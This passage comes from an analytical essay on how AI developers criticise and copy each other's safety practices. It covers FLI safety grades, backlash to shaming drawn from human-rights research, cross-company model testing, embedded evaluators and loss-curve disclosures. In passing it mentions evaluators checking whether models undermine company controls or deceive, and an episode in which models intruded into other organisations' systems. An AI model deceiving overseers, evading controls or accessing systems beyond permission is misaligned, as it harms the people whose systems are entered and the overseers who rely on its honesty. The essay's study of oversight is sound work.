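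Keeping this norm would have required the greatest sacrifice of any in these cases. Critics would have had to threaten Anthropic with an even greater loss to make it keep the norm, while competition pushed the company to abandon it.

Peer criticism also works differently when a developer's safety pledge depends on what its competitors do. If a developer has promised to pause unconditionally, showing that a rival's safeguards are inadequate puts pressure on the rival without changing the developer's own obligation. But if the pledge applies only while competitors take similar precautions, the same criticism helps show that this condition has not been met, and the developer can cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards. The institute's reviewers warned that such conditional pledges encourage a race to the bottom.

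### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI developers since before the Grok 4 dispute. Its indexes are the industry's closest equivalent to Indonesia's colour ratings for factories. The *FLI AI Safety Index*, published in July 2025, found modest progress at some companies but a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety". New editions followed in December 2025 and July 2026.

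For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, including their tests for dangerous abilities, protection of whistleblowers and records of harmful incidents. The institute drew on public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in six areas, although each expert covered only some areas. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

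| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In December, xAI had come fourth (Fortune, 2025). By July it had fallen to seventh, although it had since published more cards and a new framework. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests, which included no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure linking breaches of xAI's thresholds to decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

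This is discouraging for anyone who hoped the first card would improve practice, but xAI's fall doesn't prove that its testing got worse. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI had answered the institute's previous survey but not this one, so reviewers had less information about it. Only 0.23 points separated fifth place from seventh. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth partly reflects a more detailed safety framework, which it published as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

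The four companies that had retreated from their promises to pause took the top four places. All four had published or updated their frameworks during the same period, so counting documents would have shown progress even as the companies dropped some of the most demanding promises in them.

The institute has an advantage over a rival developer as a critic, because it sells no AI models and grades every company on the same indicators. But it isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. The institute also can't inspect companies itself, so it has to assume that their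 official reports are truthful. It says it can't assess how well they protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half of the companies now answer it, when few were interested at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the index, and a company can fill in a questionnaire without making its models any safer. Five of the eight companies in the December edition took part, which Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, called a "win for transparency". In the July edition, five of nine did. xAI stopped answering despite the low grades.

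Rivals' researchers may also find it harder to criticise xAI now than in 2025. Willison reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was renting capacity in two of xAI's data centres and Google had bought capacity too. An Anthropic researcher who called xAI reckless today would be criticising one of their employer's suppliers, which makes such criticism less likely, though more believable when it happens.

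### Documents published and conduct changed

Outsiders can see a new document much more easily than a change in how a company tests or protects its models, so "none known" in this table doesn't mean that nothing changed:

| Case | Known critics | Documents published afterwards | Conduct changed afterwards | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late, spring 2025 | Outsiders, and a brief remark by an Anthropic researcher | The card, weeks late | None known | White House commitments |
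| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a card, April 2025 | Outsiders, and the same brief remark | No separate card | None known | White House commitments, though they arguably didn't apply |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a card, July 2025 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders | A card and framework in August, then cards for later models | xAI added filters, but later test results were mixed | Press coverage, EU duties, cloud customers and an overdue promise |
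| xAI breaks its own framework with Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | AI Lab Watch | A replacement framework in December | None known | California's law |
| OpenAI allegedly breaks California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A watchdog group | None known; OpenAI disputed the claim | None known | Possible fines |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers | None restoring the promise by June 2026 | None known | Competition, which favoured dropping it |

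## When criticism provokes defiance

Most of the developers criticised in 2025 and 2026 either published a document or carried on as before. Some targets of criticism do worse, by breaking the norm more often, hiding their breaches better, or persuading others that the norm was always foolish. Any of these is a backlash, and the most visible form is defiance, in which the target openly refuses to comply and often presents the refusal as a virtue.

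Criticism can backfire in at least seven ways, and several can happen at once:

- **Anger at lost status.** The target feels humiliated and resists, even if complying would cost less.
- **Closing ranks.** People who identify with the target defend it because an outsider has attacked it.
- **Applause.** An audience that dislikes the accuser rewards the target for standing firm.
- **Counter-accusation.** The target attacks the accuser's motives or record, and people stop discussing the original breach.
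- **Attack on the norm.** The target argues that nobody should follow the rule.
- **Punishment of informants.** The target retaliates against whoever supplied the evidence.
- **Concealment.** The target keeps breaking the norm but makes the breach harder to see.

### Shame, guilt and group loyalty

The political scientist Jack Snyder (2019) argues in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that human rights campaigners misjudge the emotions they provoke. He distinguishes guilt, which people feel about something they did and can put right, from shame, which they feel about what they are and may see no way to change. People who feel ashamed therefore often turn their anger on the critic.

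A rival's researcher can easily provoke both. "You released this model without a system card" describes an act that the developer can correct in a week. Publishing a card won't necessarily change a judgment of the developer's character, such as "You are a reckless company." The complaints about Grok 4 included both kinds of criticism.

Group membership makes the problem worse. The psychologist Henri Tajfel put people into groups at random, gave them no shared task, and found that they still favoured their own group, even when this left it with less overall. Snyder infers that people whose self-esteem depends on their nation will rally to it when foreigners condemn it, and that leaders can recruit them to resist. He concedes that Tajfel's volunteers had learned group loyalty throughout their lives, so the experiments can't prove that self-esteem caused the favouritism. This limitation hardly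 matters for an AI company, because its employees have learned the same loyalty.

Snyder also looked at ten recent Human Rights Watch reports and judged that six to eight of them shamed the government concerned. In all ten, the abuse reflected attitudes widespread in the country, so citizens who shared those attitudes could feel accused along with the government.

His argument is mostly a theory built from research on individuals and small groups, and he doesn't measure how governments behave after being shamed. But it implies that shaming is less likely to backfire if it concerns a particular act, comes from a member of the group or someone the group respects, and lets the target regain good standing. Chinese nationalists helped end foot-binding by telling other Chinese people that the practice made their country look backward. An AI researcher could similarly tell a rival developer's staff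 that a missing safety report embarrasses the whole profession.

Criticism can also upset people other than its intended targets. Snyder cites research by Galia Press-Barnathan, who argues that boycotts of Israel hurt cosmopolitan Israelis but don't bother committed nationalists. In an AI company, a rival's criticism may most upset the safety researchers, who already agree with it and don't choose the release date.

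### Terman on criticism between rivals

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied UN human rights reviews and found that states accept more criticism from their friends. Terman extended the argument in her 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. In an interview with the University of Chicago, she called it a tragedy that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

Governments listen most to their friends, but a government that condemns an ally risks losing trade or military cooperation, so it usually holds back. It risks little by condemning an enemy, and doing so may damage the enemy's reputation whether or not the enemy complies. Some critics may prefer that the abuse continue, because it gives them more to condemn.

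Terman compares the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in 2018 with the case of Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom an Iranian court had sentenced to death by stoning. The United States was reluctant to punish Saudi Arabia, an important partner. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that the Saudis released some dissidents in response to the limited criticism they received, and would have gone further under sustained pressure.

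Western governments condemned Iran much more strongly. Terman believes that this made it harder for Iran's leaders to give way, because doing so would have looked like surrender to Western bullying. Brazil, which was on better terms with Iran, then joined in and offered Ashtiani asylum. Iran didn't stone her, and Terman thinks Brazil's pressure was much more effective than that of countries such as France. But if the Western campaign brought the case to Brazil's attention, the shaming still helped.

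Uganda is Terman's main example of applause. Its parliament took up a bill against homosexuality in 2009, and Western donors condemned it and suspended aid. Terman explains in CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective* that many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence. President Yoweri Museveni apparently wanted something milder, but he signed it in front of the international media. The constitutional court later struck the law down because too few legislators were present for the vote. Many people think Museveni controlled the court, so the ruling let him drop the law without seeming to give in. Terman argues that by then the dispute had made hostility to gay people part of the country's identity.

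Terman's pattern has many exceptions, since allies make demanding recommendations to each other in the UN reviews. The AI industry may fit the pattern better than states do, because nearly every developer able to judge another's safety work also competes with it.

### Experiments on public opinion

Terman tested in an experiment whether ordinary people react defensively. She told some Americans that a human rights organisation was criticising other countries over criminal justice, and told the rest that it was criticising the United States. The second group was less supportive of the campaign and less willing to donate. Its members were also more nationalistic, less supportive of human rights in general, and more positive about their own country's record.

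The design doesn't show how much of the difference was a backlash. The comparison group also read about criticism, but of foreigners, and this may have changed its views too. A third group that read about no criticism would have helped separate the two effects.

Terman says that studies in China and Israel had similar results. Some researchers, including Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, who studies how Chinese citizens react to foreign criticism, argue that criticism from a geopolitical rival is especially likely to backfire because people see it as a politically motivated attack on their nation. *The End of Shame?* (Albek, 2025) discusses this research and examines how governments encourage such a reaction.

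Albek first collected what 20 governments said after critics condemned them for killings, torture and similar abuses. Honduras ignored the criticism, and Guinea offered policy changes without addressing it. The other 18 tried to justify what they had done, usually by describing the victims as a threat. Fourteen disputed the credibility of the criticism and 11 appealed to national sovereignty. Sixteen used at least two of these arguments, apparently to see which would work.

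She then tested the arguments on 2,194 people in the Philippines in June 2024. Everyone read about an imaginary protest in which police, on government orders, attacked peaceful demonstrators and killed two. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that Amnesty International had condemned the attack, and three other groups each read the condemnation followed by one of the government's three replies.

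| What people read | Approval of how the government handled the protest | Support for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty's condemnation alone | +7 points | +4 points |
| Condemnation, then a justification by the government | +20 points | +15 points |

*Changes from the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

The sovereignty and credibility replies also raised support, but less than the justification did. Condemnation alone had no effect on people who already disliked the government, but the replies increased even their approval of the crackdown.

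These results are bad news for Amnesty, but they may exaggerate the problem for AI developers. Few people are as attached to an AI company as they are to their country, so a rival's criticism probably won't make many customers defend the company. Employees and enthusiastic users are more likely to. The success of the justification is more worrying, because a developer can easily argue that it had to release a model quickly to keep up with China or a less careful competitor. No one in Albek's experiment read the justification without the condemnation, so the study can't show whether criticism made people more receptive to the justification.

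In the survey experiments by Tingley and Tomz, however, foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of keeping their country's climate commitments. Albek notes that studies in which shaming increases opposition to abuse have mostly come from Western democracies. The subject may matter as well, since people may find it easier to accept that their country should cut its emissions faster than that its police commit murder.

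Defenders of shaming also reply that early resistance doesn't mean failure. In the "spiral model" of Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, governments under pressure make concessions they don't mean. Critics then hold them to their word, and some governments gradually comply. Case studies from Latin America and South Africa supported the model, though Albek points out that the successes came around the end of the Cold War, when conditions were unusually favourable. The model is also hard to refute, since supporters can always say that a defiant government needs more time.

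Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Albek and Terman asked people for their opinions shortly after having them read a few sentences. Supporters of shaming point to what governments did over several years, and a government can lose an argument with its critics and still gain support from its own voters.

### Retaliation and concealment

A target can sometimes punish the people who informed on it more easily than it can answer the accusation. In 2002 a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and people around the world sent petitions. Some of the campaign's claims about the case were wrong. Local activists faced reprisals and accusations of working with foreigners, and they publicly asked Western groups to stop.

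Christoph Steinert and Hannah Smidt studied this risk systematically in a 2025 paper, summarised in PoliSciData's *When Human Rights Complaints Backfire*. The paper concerns complaints to independent experts appointed by the UN. These experts write to governments about alleged abuses, and their public letters often name the organisations and people involved. A government can therefore use a letter to identify those causing it trouble.

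More repressive countries attract more complaints, so Steinert and Smidt needed a source of variation in the number of letters that was unrelated to any one country. They used the number of newly appointed experts, who send fewer letters while they learn the job. They estimated that each additional letter increased repression of civil society groups by 6.5% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores normally vary). It increased reported reprisals against people who worked with UN human rights bodies by 24.3% of a standard deviation. The effect appeared in democracies as well as autocracies.

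They also surveyed 66 of the 485 organisations that letters had named in 15 countries. In the main analysis, an organisation's relations with its government became much worse after a letter named it, but in some simpler versions the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A worldwide crackdown that coincided with a change in the number of new experts could also distort the estimates, because that number is the same for every country in a given year. Earlier research by Schoner found that complaints to a UN committee were associated with better treatment of citizens overall. The two findings could both be true, since complaints may protect the public while endangering those who make them.

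Critics of AI developers are most convincing when they give details that other people can check, but a detail about an unpublished test may reveal which employee disclosed it. Outsiders can notice a missing system card on their own, but they usually need an informant to learn that a test was badly designed, and the developer may have only a few people to suspect.

Retaliation can also reach critics outside a company. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about California's AI safety bill. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk and said it wanted to know whether a competitor was behind some of its critics. Whatever OpenAI's reason, a small organisation might hesitate to criticise a company that can respond with a subpoena.

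Other targets respond to criticism by hiding the evidence rather than attacking the critic. Albek describes research on governments that hand repression over to friendly militias or set up commissions of inquiry with no real power. AI developers can simply disclose less, because much of what they disclose is voluntary. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey after the institute gave it poor grades.

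### Counter-accusations in the AI industry

An AI developer that wants to discredit a safety-minded rival can draw on existing suspicions. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks didn't run an AI developer, so this wasn't peer criticism, but it showed that an influential official saw Anthropic's warnings as a business tactic. A company that Anthropic criticised might expect sympathy from officials like him, which would raise its gain from defiance in the earlier inequality. No developer is known to have profited in this way.

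Less partisan observers have similar doubts. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from describing a real danger.

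Uljan Sharka went much further. He runs Domyn, which the EU chose to build an open-source European model. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), he accused both companies of lying. He said that AI progress has plateaued, that the companies train their models to behave alarmingly, and that talk of doom props up their valuations before they go public. OpenAI and Anthropic say their fears are real and come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen.

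This attacks the norm as well as the companies, because there is little point in testing for invented dangers. Sharka's evidence was his own experience of building AI systems, which he described as "digital books" that do what people tell them to. His theory also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI would pause its largest training run in August and cut off paying customers. As VandeHei points out, Domyn sells a competing product, so Sharka has the same kind of commercial motive he accuses the two companies of having. Outsiders can't check the companies' private tests to settle the matter.

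xAI was less defiant than Musk's reputation might suggest. It never answered the complaints that Grok 4 lacked a model card, but it later published one. It also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code while attacking other parts of the rules. This let it comply with one norm and still tell sympathetic listeners that it opposed the wider system.

All seven routes have a possible example in AI, but each example has another plausible explanation:

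| Route | Closest AI case | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at lost status | Altman's long reply to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials | He saw a chance to promote OpenAI's products |
| Closing ranks | OpenAI's president reposts an employee's attack on Anthropic | He already held that view |
| Applause | Sacks's hostility to Anthropic, which its rivals could exploit | He may simply oppose AI regulation |
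| Counter-accusation | Altman calls Anthropic "authoritarian" | He may sincerely believe it |
| Attack on the norm | Sharka says the dangers are a lie | He wasn't answering criticism of Domyn |
| Punishment of informants | OpenAI's subpoena to Calvin | Its legal fight with Musk |
| Concealment | xAI deletes a passage about government tests from its first card | An error in the passage, or a request to remove it |

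These are anecdotes. Nobody has compared criticised developers with similar ones that weren't criticised, as Johnson did with workplaces, or tested how criticised developers' staff and customers react. The table shows only that the routes are possible in this industry, not how common they are.

### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Anthropic responded very differently to Calvin in October 2026. The press had obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden much state law. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and some were "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) observed that a company long seen as promoting safety was now on the defensive.

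Anthropic's first answer didn't satisfy its critics. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complained that Cimino addressed details without acknowledging the central problem. Calvin made a similar complaint on 19 October. By the next day, Anthropic had said it would revise the bill.

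Calvin had also listed nine things that made him doubt the company. On 21 October Amodei replied at length on X, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces both lists. Amodei accepted that three of the nine could have been handled better:

- Anthropic had told Congress that its models' intrusions into other organisations' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. It later walked this back.
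- After the White House Accord, it had commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It had circulated the draft bill.

Amodei defended the other six. Four concerned Anthropic's growth, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and he called these ordinary business. The remaining two were dropping the unconditional promise to pause and creating a weaker set of rules alongside the company's main safety policy. He said Anthropic needed the flexibility.

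Amodei then listed nine of his decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). He thanked Calvin, called the criticism constructive and honest, and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

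The reply was gracious, but the concessions were fairly easy to make. Amodei conceded points on a letter, a remark and a draft that Anthropic had already agreed to revise, but not on the computing deals or the promise to pause, which would have been much harder to change. In Albek's terms, he justified the decisions that were hard to reverse and apologised for some of the others. Still, the bill matters because a change to its text could affect every developer if Congress passed it.

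A civil answer was easier because Calvin sells no AI models, accepts the norms that Anthropic says it follows, and speaks for people whose good opinion the company wants. His list also named particular decisions, which Amodei could answer one by one. A month later, Amodei was harsher about rival AI leaders, accusing them of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). That fits Terman's theory, but two statements on different subjects are very weak evidence.

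### When to expect defiance

The best-supported warning sign of defiance is a hostile relationship between critic and target, although its effect in the UN reviews was small. Most rival developers have such a relationship. They could partly offset its effect by criticising particular acts, as Snyder advises, or by leaving the accusation to someone with no product to sell.

Defiance is also more likely when the target never accepted the norm. Terman told CISAC that shaming works best when the target is a strong ally and both sides share the norm. A developer that usually publishes system cards has already accepted that they matter, so a critic only has to point out that one is missing. Sharka could dismiss the same complaint as part of the lie.

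A third sign is an audience that punishes leaders for giving way. Terman suspects that democracies may be more prone to defiance than autocracies because elected leaders depend more on an indignant public. An AI company's chief executive may also find it hard to back down if the company depends on politicians or customers who despise safety rules.

Targets also need a way to comply without appearing to surrender. Museveni had a court ruling, and Indonesia's polluters had six months of private warning before the public saw their ratings. A disclosure law can do the same for an AI developer, because the developer can say it is obeying the law rather than a competitor. xAI did something like this in December 2025, when it described its new safety framework as complying with California's law and did not mention its rivals' complaints.

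## How AI developers copy each other's safety practices

A developer can adopt a rival's safety practice without admitting fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have copied each other this way since 2025, and they did so more openly than xAI responded to its critics. But they sometimes copied only part of a practice, and they usually had other reasons to act.

### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on 27 August, a week after xAI released its first model card.

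When OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 invent facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as developing biological weapons. But it judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, which is easy to believe because Anthropic had nothing to gain from that finding.

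The companies had in effect agreed to criticise each other. Neither had to rely on the other's published documents, as Barak and Marks did with Grok 4, and neither looked like an aggressor. Each could embarrass the other equally, which could have softened their criticism, but both published unflattering results.

There is little sign that the exercise made models safer. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, and said the new model already did better on several of the problems the tests covered.

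### The moves of autumn 2026

The two companies began copying each other on a larger scale in September 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, begins an assessment inside Anthropic |
| September | Amodei promises that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators |
| 12 September | Altman says that OpenAI will do the same |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord, which asks for external auditors |
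| 15 October | Anthropic announces its arrangement with METR |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings on Anthropic |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss |
| 4 December | Anthropic publishes its own |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers slow down enough for safety work to catch up. As a first step, each would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to what an employee has. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to make those rivals do the same.

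Altman replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman also wrote that OpenAI had for weeks been discussing the need to slow down. He promised almost immediately to copy Anthropic, but OpenAI took another 65 days to sign up any assessors.

### What each company gave its evaluators

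Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Those terms were better than METR's earlier ones. Under the earlier terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it redacted nothing.

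OpenAI gave its four assessors narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

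Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in one of those models, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

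Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

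Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers told the broadcaster NPR the same thing (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI had copied the name of the practice and some of its substance. It may still copy the rest, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

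### What METR found at Anthropic

None of OpenAI's embedded assessors has reported yet, so the only detailed results come from METR's work at Anthropic. That spring, METR had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) published that review with an updated one, which took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

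The assessment that began in August went much deeper. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but METR didn't ask to use those models.

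METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of many benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

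These numbers conflicted with the impression Anthropic had given the public. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

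The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

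On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the statement, but lawyers preparing a share sale also have strong reasons to disclose such information.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work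 harder to check.

An embedded evaluator can therefore see evidence that a rival's researcher can't, but the public has to trust much of its assessment without seeing that evidence. METR told readers where the redactions affected its conclusions. With that kind of disclosure, outsiders at least know that a company is withholding something.

### The loss curves

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training teach it to be useful. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. The lower the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the higher its loss. If a model always gave the right token a 50% chance, its loss would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

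Developers usually guard these figures closely because rivals can use them to judge how good a developer's training methods are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) nevertheless published OpenAI's. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, and linked to Amodei's essay. He also proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

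Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledged that it had measured the loss on a fairly small set of text, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Anthropic responded to Pachocki's article in only 12 days. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called the article "a valuable contribution" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". He published a curve that starts with the first Claude model in 2023. It includes three models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), while OpenAI's curve included one.

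Kaplan did not endorse loss as a limit on its own. Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. For example, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Anthropic warned that developers who reached the limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train models, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

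Different developers' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the same word a 25% chance. The first encodes it as one token and has a loss of −ln(0.25), or 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% chance, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. Both predict the word equally well, but the second model's loss would look much closer to Pachocki's limit.

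By publishing its own loss figures, OpenAI may also have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that a responsible developer had to keep such figures private. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had no inside information, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December some of what it had withheld in November.

### Leading by example, and who gains

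Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". He says a careful developer publishes safety techniques that others can use, shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, and attracts talented people whom rivals then want to win back. He concedes that when a company stays ahead to have more influence, it also pushes everyone to go faster.

The autumn's events partly support him. Altman explicitly endorsed Amodei's idea, and Pachocki presented OpenAI's disclosure as a contribution to the same project. But Anthropic also followed OpenAI's lead on loss, so developers don't only copy the one that claims the strongest commitment to safety.

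A more cynical explanation is that the leading developers benefit from slowing down together. Suppose two of them each have to spend $10 billion on a new model to keep up with the other. If both wait a year, neither loses ground and both delay the expense. Amodei wrote that coordination could buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Large companies can also absorb the cost of audits and evaluators more easily than small ones.

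The leading developers would benefit most from rules that slowed everyone equally. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at a fixed level of loss while weaker competitors continued until they reached it too, the leaders would lose some of their advantage.

Each company's choice of measure could also reflect its own interests. A simple limit on loss per token would restrain Anthropic sooner because of how its models divide text. McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Anthropic might find a limit on computing power easier to meet. Kaplan's objections to loss are sound whatever his motives, but OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would have raised them against a measure that favoured it.

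### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and led a team there, thinks the company's distrust of its rivals is a serious obstacle to this kind of cooperation (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). Zarkesh wrote the letter roughly three months after resigning, and it came out on 26 November, between the two companies' disclosures of their loss.

Zarkesh's argument starts from the belief that Anthropic's leaders and staff sincerely want to do good. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to develop AI safely, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety policy that might slow the company down. But Anthropic can defend its speed on these grounds only if its competitors are worse, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI.

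Individual employees have the same problem. According to Zarkesh, people who have built their identity on altruism find it deeply uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. They can avoid that discomfort by staying cynical about OpenAI.

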